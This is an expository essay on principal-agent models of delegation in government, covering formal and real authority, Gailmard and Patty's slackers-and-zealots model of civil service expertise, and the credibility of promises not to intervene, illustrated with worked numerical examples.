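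Too much alignment can also discourage research. In one of Stephenson's examples, an environmental agency must decide whether to adopt a rule whose benefit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The agency puts the rule's cost at 40 and the legislature puts it at 60. The legislature can impose procedures that make adoption more burdensome for the agency. A burden of 20 would align their preferences exactly, so an informed agency would adopt the rule only when the benefit exceeded 60. But the agency's incentive to find out the benefit is strongest when the burden is 10, because an uninformed agency would then be indifferent between adopting the rule and dropping it.

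Suppose the research costs the agency 10. With a burden of 20, the research is worth only 8 to the agency, so it skips the research and drops the rule, and the legislature gains nothing. With a burden of 15, the research is worth slightly more than 10, so the agency does it and adopts the rule whenever the benefit exceeds 55. The legislature's expected gain is then about 7.9, compared with the 8 it would get from an informed and perfectly aligned agency.

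In another example, the agency and the legislature agree completely, but the agency can study either the rule's costs or its benefits. The cost study takes effort worth 4 and improves the expected outcome by 5. The benefit study takes effort worth 12 and improves it by 12.5. Doing both would take effort worth 16 and improve it by only 15. The agency therefore chooses the cost study, which leaves it 1 better off, rather than the benefit study, which would leave it 0.5 better off. If the legislature forbids the agency to consider costs, the agency does the benefit study instead, and the legislature, which doesn't bear the effort, gains 12.5 instead of 5. A legislature may therefore benefit from forbidding even a perfect ally to consider relevant evidence.

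### Formal and real authority

In the pollutant model, only the agency investigates. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, let the principal investigate as well. They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For instance, shareholders may have formal authority over a board of directors that really follows the executives.

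In their model, a principal and an agent must choose one of several projects, or none:

1. The principal decides who will have formal authority.
2. Both parties investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Each bears a cost that rises with the effort put in.
3. The party without formal authority recommends a project.
4. The party with formal authority chooses.

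All the projects look the same beforehand, and some would be very bad, so nobody chooses one at random. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her and the agent's favourite is worth v to him. On average, the principal gets αB if they carry out the agent's favourite, and the agent gets βv if they carry out hers. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well each party's favourite suits the other.

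Suppose the principal keeps formal authority. If she learns the payoffs, she picks her own favourite and ignores the agent's advice. If she learns nothing but the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, because αB is better than nothing. The agent therefore has real authority only when he is informed and she isn't. His expected benefit, before the cost of his effort, is

Eβv + (1 − E)ev.

Each small increase in e is worth (1 − E)v per unit to the agent. If the principal is informed 40% of the time, 40% of the agent's discoveries make no difference to the decision. He therefore has less reason to investigate when she investigates more closely, because she is more likely to overrule him.

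If the agent has formal authority, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed and otherwise follows the principal's recommendation. The marginal benefit of raising e is now (1 − βE)v, which is larger than (1 − E)v unless β is 1, so he works harder. The principal investigates less, since she can influence the decision only when he has learned nothing, and this increases his effort further.

The principal gives up the power to choose the project when she and the agent are both informed and want different ones. In those cases, her payoff falls from B to whatever the agent's favourite project is worth to her.

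Suppose, for example, that B and v are both 1 and that learning with probability x costs x². Suppose also that the two parties favour the same project with probability p, and that when they favour different projects, each party's favourite is worth nothing to the other. Then α and β both equal p.

| p | Who decides | Principal learns | Agent learns | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Principal | 43% | 29% | 0.327 |
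| 0.5 | Agent | 29% | 43% | 0.296 |
| 0.8 | Principal | 38% | 31% | 0.391 |
| 0.8 | Agent | 31% | 38% | 0.398 |

Delegation makes the agent work harder in both cases, but it benefits the principal only when p is 0.8. This fits the second version of the ally principle, that closer agents should get more discretion.

The first version, that the closest agent is the best one to choose, is less secure. If α stays at 0.8 but β falls to 0.5, the agent's projects suit the principal as well as before, but hers suit him less. When the agent has formal authority, he now learns 43% of the time instead of 38%, and her payoff rises from 0.398 to 0.424. He works harder because he has more to lose if the decision falls to her, just as the biased agency ran the tests to avoid a limit of 1/2. Aghion and Tirole similarly conclude that an agent's trust in his principal is a reason for her to keep formal authority.

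A principal can also encourage initiative without giving up formal authority, by making herself too busy to interfere. In an extension of the model with several subordinates, Aghion and Tirole show that she should always take on more of them than she can comfortably handle. If everyone's effort stayed the same, the last subordinate wouldn't bring in enough to justify the attention he required. But with so many to supervise, she can't investigate everyone's projects closely, so all of them have more reason to do their own research. Promising to work less wouldn't have the same effect, because nobody would believe her.

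### When delegation reduces effort

Delegation doesn't always motivate the agent to work harder. Aghion and Tirole report a referee's counterexample, in which the agent already knows of a project that he prefers to the principal's favourite but that would harm her. If he has formal authority, he can choose this project without investigating anything, so delegation can make him work less. They answer that the principal would forbid the project in advance, or keep a veto over it if she might learn only later that it was harmful. In Stephenson's terms, she has to stop delegation from improving the agent's default payoff.

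The timing of effort also matters. In *Delegation and incentives*, Bester and Krähmer (2008) study an agent who works on a project after he or the principal has chosen it. His effort depends on his pay and on the project. They find that taking this effort into account makes the principal less likely to delegate the choice. If the agent has limited liability, which restricts how far she can make him pay for failure, she should never delegate it. This result is consistent with the argument about learning, because the effort in their model comes after the decision. But many agents both investigate a policy and carry it out, and discretion that encourages them to investigate won't necessarily encourage them to put effort into carrying it out.

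Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, find that delegation can reduce effort even before the decision. In their model, the principal's knowledge complements the agent's, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model it makes the agent's knowledge redundant. The agent searches for an idea, and if he finds one, the principal investigates how good it is for each of them. Without further information, either would go ahead with it.

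Their motivating example is Steve Jobs at Apple, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Apple's designers often said that his interventions motivated them. Orzach and Quist suggest that this was because he discarded designs they hadn't realised were bad, and his tastes were close enough to theirs that they usually welcomed this.

Suppose an idea is equally likely to be any of four types. Two types are worth 4 to both parties, and one is worth −3 to both. The last is worth −1 to the agent but 2 to the principal. Her investigation succeeds with probability x at a cost of x².

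- If the principal has the right to decide, she investigates with a 37.5% chance of success, because she can reject the idea that would cost her 3. Her checking protects the agent from the same loss, and finding an idea is worth 1.28 to him on average.
- If the agent has the right to decide, he would also use her findings to reject the idea that she likes and he doesn't. She therefore has less reason to investigate, and her chance of success falls to 12.5%. Finding an idea is now worth only 1.13 to him, so he puts less effort into searching.

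Delegation still motivates the agent in this model if the principal would otherwise reject most of the ideas he likes. Orzach and Quist also prove that the principal delegates only when doing so makes the agent work harder. If this is right, we would expect high effort in organisations that chose to delegate, even if delegation would have reduced effort in those that did not.

An earlier paper, *Empowerment in Teams* (Orzach and Quist, 2022), studies a principal who doesn't investigate. Delegation always motivates an agent who works alone, but it can demotivate both agents when there are two and their work is complementary. Each agent can learn about one aspect of the available projects, and each wants to go ahead with a project only if he has learned about his own aspect. If the principal gives the decision to the first agent, the second agent's research is wasted whenever the first has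 learned nothing. The second agent may then do less research, which makes the first agent's research less valuable and gives the first agent less reason to do any. This problem is worst when the principal's interests are close to the agents' combined interests, which is also when she would gain most from delegating to an agent who worked alone.

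## Gailmard and Patty's model of slackers and zealots

In the models so far, the principal knows how much her agent cares about the decision, but a legislature staffing an agency often doesn't. Some recruits care about clean air or safe workplaces, others want only a salary, and interviewers may not be able to tell them apart. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), Gailmard and Patty asked how a legislature can get expertise from such recruits when they must learn on the job and the legislature cannot pay them for learning.

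The designers of the American civil service hoped it would eventually be staffed by people of *neutral competence*, who use their expertise to carry out the politicians' wishes and have no agenda of their own. According to Gailmard and Patty, Herbert Kaufman's classic account of this ideal assumed that the experts already existed, and that the government had only to find them, hire them and shield them from politics. But new recruits don't know an agency's records system or the fine points of its policies, and this knowledge is worth much less in any other job.

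A bureaucrat faces a *hold-up* problem because he may not invest in expertise if he fears losing the gains once he has it. He might lose his job. Gailmard and Patty (2004), in a draft of *Slackers and Zealots*, point out that he might also keep it and see politicians use his knowledge for ends he dislikes. In their model, a legislature needs to offer both job security and discretion to get him to invest, since job security protects him only from the first risk and discretion from the second.

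### Two periods and two types

The outcome is again y + ε, where y is the policy and ε is a shock, and the legislature wants it to be 0. Only an expert can see the shock, which has a mean and median of zero. A player's loss is the distance between the outcome and the player's ideal outcome, not the square of that distance. If the bureaucrat has discretion D, he may choose any policy from −D to D, so if D = 0, he must set y = 0.

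A zealot wants an outcome of b, which is above 0 and the same for all zealots. A slacker cares only about his pay. Each recruit is a zealot with probability z. He knows his own type, but the legislature doesn't. The game then runs as follows:

1. The legislature sets a newcomer's discretion, D₁.
2. The bureaucrat decides whether to become an expert, at a cost c to himself. The legislature sees whether he does.
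3. The shock occurs, the bureaucrat sets policy, and he earns the government wage r.
4. He either leaves for an outside job at wage w or tries to stay. If he tries, he keeps his job with probability ρ, which measures job security.
5. If he stays, the legislature sets his new discretion, D₂, and he sets policy again after a fresh shock. An expert can see this shock too, at no further cost. If he goes, a new recruit takes his place and starts from step 1.

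A zealot still cares about the agency's policy after he leaves. For instance, a toxicologist who moves to a private laboratory still wants the pollution limit to be right. When he decides whether to stay, he therefore has to consider who would replace him.

### What the four assumptions do

Gailmard and Patty assume that the outside wage w is higher than the government wage r. If it weren't, everyone would try to stay, and the legislature would keep its slackers along with its zealots. Gailmard and Patty cite a 1997 Congressional Budget Office comparison that supports the assumption for senior managers and analysts.

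Gailmard and Patty also assume that the cost of expertise, c, is between one and two times a zealot's expected loss in a single period when policy stays at 0 whatever the shock. Zealots then won't learn for the sake of one period but might for two. If c were lower, even short-term zealots would learn, and if it were higher, no grant of discretion could persuade any zealot to learn.

Gailmard and Patty's last two assumptions about behaviour don't follow from the payoffs. A slacker doesn't care which policy he sets, so they assume that an uninformed slacker sets the same one as an uninformed zealot. This keeps the results from depending on arbitrary choices. They also assume that a zealot hired in the second period will learn if zealots hired in the first period do. In the two-period game he has no later period in which to use his knowledge, so his payoffs alone would rule this out. I discuss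 their defence of the assumption below.

### Who learns and who stays

A slacker earns r if he stays and w if he leaves, so he leaves. Expertise costs him c and changes neither wage, so he never acquires it.

A zealot who hasn't learned also leaves. The legislature can set y = 0 without his help, and discretion would only let him shift policy towards b, so it gives him none if he stays. He might as well take the higher wage outside. Anyone who stays is therefore an expert zealot, and the legislature can infer his type without ever observing it.

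Whether a zealot learns depends on what he gains in each period. Let I(D) be his expected policy loss when an informed zealot has discretion D, and let U(D) be his expected loss when an uninformed bureaucrat has it. Learning and then trying to stay is worthwhile if

[U(D₁) − I(D₁)] + ρ[zI(D₁) + (1 − z)U(D₁) − I(D₂) − (w − r)] ≥ c.

The first bracket is his gain from making an informed decision now. The second is his gain from staying, which equals the loss he would expect under a random replacement, minus his loss if he decides himself, minus the pay he gives up. He receives this second gain only if he keeps his job, so greater job security raises the highest cost he is willing to bear. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a patronage system would produce less expertise than a protected civil service even if both hired the same people.

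The legislature must also want experts. If it sets policy itself in both periods, it loses 2A, where A is its expected loss from y = 0. If zealots learn, let N be its expected loss from a newcomer and E its expected loss from an expert who has stayed. An expert stays with probability ρz, so the legislature prefers to encourage learning if

N + ρzE + (1 − ρz)N < 2A.

### A worked example

Suppose the shock is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and zealots have a bias of 0.1. Suppose also that one recruit in five is a zealot, jobs are completely secure, the pay gap w − r is 0.1 and expertise costs 0.6. The assumption about costs holds because the relevant one-period loss is 0.505.

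If the legislature sets y = 0, it loses 0.5 per period on average. The best discretion to give an expert is 0.9, or 1 − b, as in the pollutant model. He can then get his ideal outcome nine times out of ten. His expected loss is 0.01 and the legislature's is 0.095.

The legislature also gives newcomers 0.9. An uninformed bureaucrat would use this discretion only to set y = 0.1, which would raise the legislature's loss from 0.5 to 0.505. The zealot loses 0.5 on average when nobody knows the shock, so an informed decision is worth 0.49 to him.

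In the first period he gains this 0.49 by learning. In the second, a replacement would be an expert one time in five, so staying saves him four fifths of 0.49, or 0.392, at a cost of 0.1 in pay. His total gain is

0.49 + 0.392 − 0.1 = 0.782,

which exceeds 0.6, so he learns and stays. He would do the same with less secure employment, as long as his chance of keeping the job was at least 38%. With complete security, he would accept a pay gap of up to 0.28.

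The legislature expects to lose 0.423 with a newcomer, because four out of five newcomers are slackers. Over the two periods it loses 0.78, compared with 1 if it sets policy itself.

### Clerkship or politicized competence

If either condition fails, the result is what Gailmard and Patty call a *regime of clerkship*, a phrase borrowed from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Bureaucrats have no discretion, learn nothing, carry out the existing policy and leave after one period. This may suit the legislature when the facts are fairly certain, or when the task is mainly to hand out money. It also fits a patronage system, in which jobs rotate among party supporters.

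If both conditions hold, the legislature can have *politicized competence*, in which zealots learn and stay while slackers leave. Gailmard and Patty prove that experienced staff then have at least as much discretion as newcomers, because the legislature knows that everyone who stayed is an expert. To an outsider, the agency may look as if it just rewards years of service. In the example, newcomers and experienced staff have equal discretion, so the reward for learning is a second period in which to use the knowledge.

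Neutral competence would require slackers to learn. An expert slacker would be ideal for the legislature, because he would offset every shock and ask for nothing beyond his wage. But a slacker receives his wage whether or not he learns, and he does not value discretion, so the legislature has no way to induce him to learn.

Raising everyone's pay doesn't help. Higher pay makes expert zealots more willing to stay, but once the government wage exceeds the outside wage, slackers stay too and still learn nothing. A government wage below the outside wage separates the two types, and a zealot's willingness to accept the lower wage is evidence that he cares about policy.

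### What happens to the ally principle

The ally principle fails here in the choice between a slacker and a zealot. If expertise were free, the legislature in the example would choose the slacker, who has no agenda that conflicts with its own. It would lose nothing with him and 0.095 per period with a zealot. When expertise is costly, the slacker doesn't acquire it. The legislature then loses 0.5 per period with him and still loses 0.095 with a zealot who has acquired expertise, so it does better with the zealot even though his goals differ from its own.

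This does not mean that the legislature should look for zealots who disagree with it more. The table below repeats the example for different biases. The second column gives the discretion the legislature would choose for newcomers if it expected zealots to learn.

| Bias b | Newcomer's discretion | Zealot's gain from learning | Do zealots learn? | Legislature's loss over two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
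| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.78 | Yes | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | Yes | 0.85 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.64 | Yes | 0.93 |
| 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.37 | No | 1.00 |

Among zealots, the legislature does best with the one whose preferences are closest to its own. A zealot with no bias uses his knowledge exactly as the legislature would, which restores neutral competence, as Gailmard and Patty acknowledge in a footnote. The remaining loss of 0.72 comes entirely from slackers. In the 2004 draft, they describe the legislature's ideal recruit as someone who shares its goals and cares intensely about the outcome, and they note that a form of the ally principle holds in their model.

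The legislature stops giving newcomers broad discretion when bias reaches about 0.31. Most newcomers are uninformed, and their attempts to shift policy towards b now hurt the legislature more than the occasional expert helps it. A zealot with little discretion can't use what he learns in his first period, so he no longer learns, and the legislature then gives nobody any discretion. Gailmard and Patty prove more generally that delegation ends when bias is large enough.

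Gailmard and Patty also say that, for a given amount of discretion, a more biased zealot is more willing to learn because he has more to lose by staying uninformed. This is true if experts have complete discretion and everyone else has none. An uninformed zealot then expects to lose 0.505 when his bias is 0.1 and 0.625 when it is 0.5, while an expert loses nothing. The claim does not hold in the worked example, where newcomers also have discretion. Even an uninformed zealot can shift policy towards b there, so bias gives him no extra reason to learn. With discretion fixed at 0.9, the value of an informed decision falls slightly, from 0.495 for an unbiased zealot to 0.49 for one with a bias of 0.1. Bias also gave no extra reason to learn under unconditional discretion in the pollutant model.

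### Free riding among zealots

A legislature does better when more of its recruits are zealots, but only up to a point, because zealots have less reason to learn when there are many of them. An expert who leaves gets the higher outside wage, and another zealot may well arrive and do the learning for him. Gailmard and Patty compare expert administration to a public good, which every zealot enjoys but would prefer someone else to provide.

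| Share of zealots | Zealot's gain from learning | Do zealots learn? | Legislature's loss over two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 | Yes | 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.68 | Yes | 0.58 |
| 57% | 0.60 | Yes | 0.44 |
| 60% | 0.59 | No | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.49 | No | 1.00 |

The legislature's loss falls as zealots become more common, then jumps when their share passes 57%. If every recruit were a zealot, a replacement would be just as good as the person who left, so staying would only mean lower pay. The benefits of learning would then have to cover its cost within one period, which the assumption about costs rules out.

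The jump is abrupt because Gailmard and Patty consider only equilibria in which all zealots make the same choice. Suppose instead that each zealot learns with some probability. When 80% of recruits are zealots, they are indifferent between learning and not learning if each learns with probability 0.71. About 57% of recruits then become experts, and the legislature's loss stays at 0.44. In this version, free riding prevents extra zealots from adding expertise but doesn't reduce the existing amount.

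The legislature might also try to offset free riding by granting more discretion. In the 2004 draft, Gailmard and Patty let it commit to a schedule of discretion in advance, and they found a third kind of equilibrium in which it commits to enough discretion to make learning worthwhile. They dropped this case in 2007 and argued that commitment wouldn't help. In the example, however, it helps a little, because the legislature can promise everyone complete discretion and so keep zealots learning until their share reaches 60%, instead of 57%. No schedule can keep them learning above that share.

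### How much depends on the assumptions

The most obvious objection is that the legislature could pay for expertise. If it can see who has learned, it could pay each of them a bonus slightly above c. Slackers would then learn, making neutral competence possible. Gailmard and Patty reply that the American civil service introduced explicit financial incentives only recently and on a limited scale. They add that their main results would survive if the legislature couldn't observe learning at all. It couldn't then pay a bonus for learning, but only expert zealots would choose to stay, so it could still safely give them discretion.

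This is a good defence of the model as a description of a civil service with fixed pay. It also implies that the impossibility of neutral competence depends on what the legislature can offer, and needn't hold for an employer who can reward learning directly. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) add wages and promotion standards and find that they can partly offset the problem.

Slackers might also learn for other reasons. One is that expertise could raise their outside wage enough to cover its cost. Gailmard and Patty allow expertise to be partly portable but have to assume that this effect is too weak to motivate slackers. A slacker who did learn for this reason would take his knowledge elsewhere after one period. Peer pressure is another possible reason. Tummers (2014), reviewing *Learning While Governing*, the book that grew out of this work, suggests that civil servants who don't care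 about policy may still acquire information because their colleagues expect it. He bases this on a general theory of behaviour and offers no evidence about how often it happens, but an agency with a strong enough professional culture could have expert slackers.

Gailmard and Patty also assume that the legislature can't punish a bureaucrat for a bad outcome. They say only that this assumption is standard and that relaxing it would be worth future work. The threat of dismissal wouldn't motivate a slacker, since he is about to leave for a better-paid job. It might restrain a zealot, who wants to stay. A fine or a bonus based on outcomes could motivate both, so the lack of such payments matters more to the result than the lack of dismissals. The later *Civil service reform, self‐selection, and bureaucratic performance* studies a manager who observes what a bureaucrat does and may then try to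 remove him.

The model also simplifies by giving all zealots the same fixed bias. Gailmard and Patty say their results require only some disagreement between the legislature and its zealots, and that complete harmony is rare. Even a legislature that can replace staff can't remake an agency each time its own goals change. This seems right, but the legislature in the model never chooses between zealots with different biases, which is the choice the ally principle is usually about.

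The shared bias also makes free riding more attractive. A zealot is happy to leave the work to a successor who wants the same outcome, but not to one who wants the opposite. When 80% of recruits are zealots and nobody learns, a zealot's gain from learning rises from 0.49 to 0.64 if he expects all his successors to want −0.1 instead of 0.1, which is enough to cover the cost. Similarly, Gailmard and Patty observe in a footnote that differences between a bureaucrat and his replacement strengthen his reason to stay.

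The remaining problem is the assumption that a newcomer learns in the second period. If the game really ended there, learning would take 0.6 from his payoff and add only 0.49, so a sitting zealot shouldn't expect him to learn. Gailmard and Patty accept that this behaviour isn't credible in a two-period game. They defend it as a shortcut for representing an agency that goes on indefinitely, where every newcomer has a future, and say that their equilibria carry over to that longer game. They also point out that the assumption works against their argument, because a zealot has more reason to learn and stay if his replacement will know nothing.

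Their defence works for the claim that discretion can produce experts, but the free-riding result depends entirely on the assumption. Without it, the zealot in the example gains about 0.89 from learning, however common zealots are. We should therefore expect free riding only in agencies where people believe their successors will also put in the effort to learn.

### From the article to the book

In *Learning While Governing*, Gailmard and Patty (2013) extend the argument from how bureaucrats acquire information to how they share it and how governments elicit it from others. They combine formal models with historical chapters on the federal civil service, the growth of the presidential staff, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's regulation of finance.

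In the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik lists four conclusions from the book's version of the slackers-and-zealots model. Without direct payment, agents develop expertise only if it brings them more discretion. Job security encourages them to develop it. Agencies lose fewer staff when promotion brings more authority. The principal supports expertise only if the agent's preferences aren't too far from her own.

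The book also questions the common view, described by Tummers, that civil servants are fully accountable if they decide as the politicians would have decided with the same information. The measures this view seems to support, limiting civil servants' discretion and making them easy to dismiss, reduce their reason to learn. The politicians may therefore get obedient officials who have little information to act on.

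Gailmard and Patty's evidence comes largely from the history of the civil service, which moved from rotating jobs among party supporters to protecting careers. In their 2007 article, they note that job security came through a series of executive orders over several decades, not through the Pendleton Act of 1883, which often gets the credit. They don't claim that the reformers intended to recruit zealots. The reformers wanted neutral experts, but on this account their system produced experts by giving people with strong views a reason to stay. The history fits that account, but governments also took on more technical work in the same period, which could have increased both expertise and discretion without either causing the other.

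## What happens when discretion can be taken back

Secure jobs kept American officials in their posts, but politicians could still overrule them or move decisions elsewhere. Suppose a statute lets an agency set the limit for a pollutant, so a toxicologist there spends two years learning how it harms the lungs. If Congress then narrows the statute, he can't get the two years back, and if he expects this, he may never start. Job security alone therefore doesn't solve the hold-up problem.

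This can happen even if the legislature made its promise sincerely, because it may prefer a narrower grant of power once the work is done.

### The cost of a weak promise

The agency in the earlier example, with a bias of 0.129, is just willing to run tests costing 0.10 in return for complete freedom to set the limit. Once the tests are over, the legislature could lower its expected loss from 0.0167 to 0.0138 by imposing the best cap for an informed agency, 1 − b.

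Assume that the legislature can impose a cap after the tests but before the agency chooses a limit, and that it then lets the choice stand. The agency can work out what will happen:

1. If θ is at most 1 − 2b, the cap doesn't bind. The agency gets its favourite limit and loses nothing.
2. If θ is higher, the agency has to settle for 1 − b. It falls short of its favourite limit by an amount that rises from 0 to 2b as θ rises to 1. Averaged over all values of θ, these shortfalls cost it (8/3)b³.
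3. If it skips the tests, the legislature sets the limit at 1/2, and the agency expects to lose 1/12 + b².

The tests are therefore worth

1/12 + b² − (8/3)b³

to the agency. The b² term is its wish to escape the legislature's choice, and the b³ term is the damage from the cap. A small increase in bias makes the tests more valuable, but a large one brings such a tight cap that they lose value again. The peak is at b = 1/4, where they are worth 5/48, or about 0.104. If they cost more than that, no agency will run them, however much it disagrees with the legislature.

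| Cost of tests | Smallest bias that works, binding promise | Legislature's loss | Smallest bias that works, no binding promise | Legislature's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.007 | 0.094 | 0.008 |
| 0.100 | 0.129 | 0.017 | 0.178 | 0.024 |
| 0.104 | 0.144 | 0.021 | 0.237 | 0.038 |
| 0.120 | 0.191 | 0.037 | None | 0.083 |

At a cost of 0.10, the legislature now needs an agency with a bias of about 0.18, and its loss rises from 0.017 to 0.024. A legislature that can't bind itself therefore has to choose an agency further from its own views than a legislature that can. But the agency's bias can't exceed 0.31, because a more biased agency would expect a cap too tight to make the tests worthwhile.

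A perfect ally need not fear losing discretion, because the legislature's best cap for him is no cap at all. If he cares enough to learn, he will do so without a binding promise. But hold-up makes bias a poorer substitute for caring about policy. With a binding promise and tests costing 0.10, enough bias could make up for an agency caring only 80% as much as the legislature. Without the promise, an agency that cares less than 96% as much won't run the tests at any level of bias.

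### When a promise not to intervene is credible

Many bosses, unlike the legislature discussed so far, can reverse a decision as well as change the rules. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, start from the claim that a boss can always overturn a subordinate, so formal authority exists only at the top. She can still delegate informally through a *relational contract*, an understanding that both sides keep because breaking it would spoil their future dealings. Gibbons, Baker and Murphy, in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, later described delegation within organisations as "necessarily informal".

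The pollutant model shows how such an understanding could work. Suppose a new pollutant turns up every year and each needs fresh tests, again costing 0.10. An agency that trusts the legislature sets the limit at θ + b. The legislature can then subtract b, impose θ, and save b². But if the agency then stops running tests, the legislature loses an extra 1/12 − b² every later year.

Let δ be the weight that the legislators give to next year's loss compared with this year's. It is low if they expect to be out of office. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if

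b² ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1/12 − b²),

which simplifies to b² ≤ δ/12. At a bias of 0.129, δ must be at least 0.2. A legislature that could only impose a cap, without working out θ from the agency's decision, would save just 0.003 by breaking its word, and a δ of about 0.04 would be enough. The more a principal can learn from watching her agent, the harder it is for her to promise restraint.

The formula also shows that bias works in two directions. The agency needs enough bias to want to run the tests, so b² must be at least c − 1/12, where c is their cost. But the legislature's promise to leave the agency alone is credible only if b² is at most δ/12. Both conditions can hold only if

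c ≤ (1 + δ)/12.

For legislators who ignore the future, the limit is 1/12, the amount the tests are worth to a perfect ally. As legislators become more patient, the limit rises towards 1/6, its value with a binding promise.

Barriers to overruling can take the place of patience. If reversing a decision lowers the legislature's payoff by at least b², it will leave the decision alone even if it deals with the agency only once. For b = 0.129, a loss of 0.0167 is enough. One such barrier is the need for agreement between a House, a Senate and a president. Another is lack of time, as with Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss, who is too busy to interfere. But the same barrier also keeps the legislature from correcting mistakes, such as a limit that is wrong by 0.129 because the agency misread its own tests.

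Tenure encourages learning in Gailmard and Patty's model, but it protects only the expert's job. His boss can still ignore him, in which case he may regret his training.

### Pay and promotion when politicians meddle

Patience may be scarce in government. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2020) note in *Public-Sector Personnel Economics* that governments are short-lived and political appointees often more so, and they conclude that relational contracts can't do much to restrain meddling. In their account, politicians can rarely write a contract that rewards civil servants for good work, and at the same time civil servants can't get an enforceable promise that politicians won't meddle. But pay scales and promotion standards are public, and courts will enforce them.

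In Cameron and colleagues' model, a political appointee hires a clerk, who may study for promotion to manager. A manager looks for a project and recommends it to the appointee. The appointee has a staff that reviews some share of these recommendations, and she can reject any recommendation. Cameron and colleagues assume that she can't credibly promise to leave the staff idle once she has hired it.

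Suppose a clerk values the time and effort needed to reach the promotion standard at 5, and a zealot values a manager's work at 3 on top of the pay. If promotion raises pay by 4, a zealot gains 2 and a slacker loses 1, so only the zealot studies. The same is true of any raise between 2 and 5. This works where a manager's skills are worth little elsewhere, as with an office manager at a department of motor vehicles.

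If private employers want the skills, as they do with bank examiners, slackers study too. The agency then has to separate slackers from zealots after promotion. If managers could earn 5 more than clerks outside the agency but only 4 more inside it, slackers leave and zealots stay. Cameron and colleagues illustrate this with two bureaus of the US Treasury. In 2011, 8.7% of staff left the bank regulator, many of them in their early years, when examiners take their professional exam. Only 4.6% left the bureau that manages the public debt. The contrast fits the model, though many other differences between the bureaus could also explain it.

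Meddling reduces the zealot's pleasure in the job. If that pleasure falls from 3 to 1, the appointee must raise his pay by at least 4, instead of 2, to get the same expertise. She is better off accepting a lower standard. The table below applies to an agency whose skills have no outside value. It uses the values from the paper's illustration, in which a good project benefits the appointee as much as a bad one harms her.

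| Chance that the appointee likes the manager's favourite project | Share of recommendations reviewed | Promotion standard, compared with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 87.5% | 0% | 78% |
| 80% | 43% | 65% |
| 70% | 67% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 9% |

When the appointee and the manager mostly agree, she accepts any project her staff hasn't found fault with, so more review leads to more rejections and less effort from the manager. Aghion and Tirole found this effect. When they mostly disagree, she rejects any project her staff hasn't approved. Review is then the manager's only chance of getting a project accepted, so more of it makes him work harder.

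The ally principle holds up well here. Managers who agree with the appointee get more freedom and acquire more expertise, whereas hold-up in the pollutant model pushed the legislature towards a more biased agency. The difference comes from what happens when the agent does nothing. The biased agency fears the limit that the legislature would set without it. A manager who recommends no project loses nothing, whatever his views, so disagreement only lowers the chance that his work will affect the decision. Which model fits better depends on whether officials fear the policy they would get by doing nothing.

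### Quitting in protest

A manager can also respond to meddling by leaving. In Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, a president builds her own policy staff in the White House and competes with the zealots in her agencies. The game has two periods, each of which runs as follows:

1. The president and the bureaucrat each try to turn an aim into a workable proposal. Each chooses a probability of success and bears a cost equal to its square.
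2. The president picks one of the finished proposals or keeps the status quo.
3. The bureaucrat carries out her decision or quits. If he quits, a slacker takes over and carries it out anyway.

An election separates the two periods, so quitting doesn't change the current policy. By quitting, the bureaucrat avoids the pain of carrying out a policy he thinks is worse than the status quo, but he loses the chance to shape policy later. He quits only if the pain exceeds the value of that chance.

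For example, suppose the status quo is 0 and the two parties are equally likely to win the next election. A president from the bureaucrat's side would want a policy of 0.75. The sitting president is from the other side and has just imposed a policy of −0.2. Every zealot who wants a policy above 0 loses 0.2 by staying to carry it out.

| Policy the zealot wants | Value of still being there next period | What he does |
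|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003 | Quits |
| 0.50 | 0.056 | Quits |
| 0.75 | 0.139 | Quits |
| 1.00 | 0.171 | Quits |
| 1.25 | 0.211 | Stays |
| 1.50 or more | 0.250 | Stays |

The extremists stay and wait for a friendlier president because they gain more from moving policy away from the status quo, while the moderates leave. The zealot at 0.75, who agrees exactly with the friendly president and would have been the most useful to her, is among those who leave. If she wins, she finds either a zealot who wants to move policy much further than she does or a slacker who has no ideas to offer.

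Moderates can also leave under a friendly president. If she imposes 0.75, anyone who wants less than 0.375 would have preferred the status quo. Cameron and de Figueiredo show that a few of these moderates stay because they hope to moderate her policy later. In the example, only those who want between about 0.371 and 0.375 stay.

The prediction that extremists stay is less secure than the prediction that moderates leave. If the hostile president had imposed −0.75, as far from the status quo as the friendly president's ideal, every zealot in the example would quit, even if certain that the friendly president would win next time, because one period of future influence isn't worth that much to any of them. Extremists will outlast an equally extreme opponent only if their careers span several elections, which a two-period model leaves out. The model also assumes that a slacker fills every vacancy,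 but an agency that could recruit new zealots would recover some of what it lost.

Presidents have little reason to prevent these departures, because they mostly hurt a later president of the other party. Higher pay could keep the moderates in place, but a president would have to give the raises to her opponents, and her rivals would benefit later.

Cameron and de Figueiredo conclude that a president always gains from having her own policy staff, even when the bureaucrat shares her goals exactly. Their formulas support this only when she wants a modest change. If she and the bureaucrat both want a policy r, she expects a payoff of r²/2 without the staff and r²(3 + r)/(2 + r)² with it, so the staff helps her only when r is below about 0.73. At r = 1, the staff lowers her payoff from 0.50 to 0.44 because the bureaucrat works less when she competes with him, even though he doesn't fear her policies.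 She would like to promise to leave the work to him, but if he believed her and worked hard, she would still want her staff to try as well.

### The case for keeping control

A principal who gives power away permanently may find that she gave it to the wrong person. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* makes the general point that delegation to central banks, courts and regulators works because legislatures and voters can monitor them, judge their performance and revoke their powers.

 

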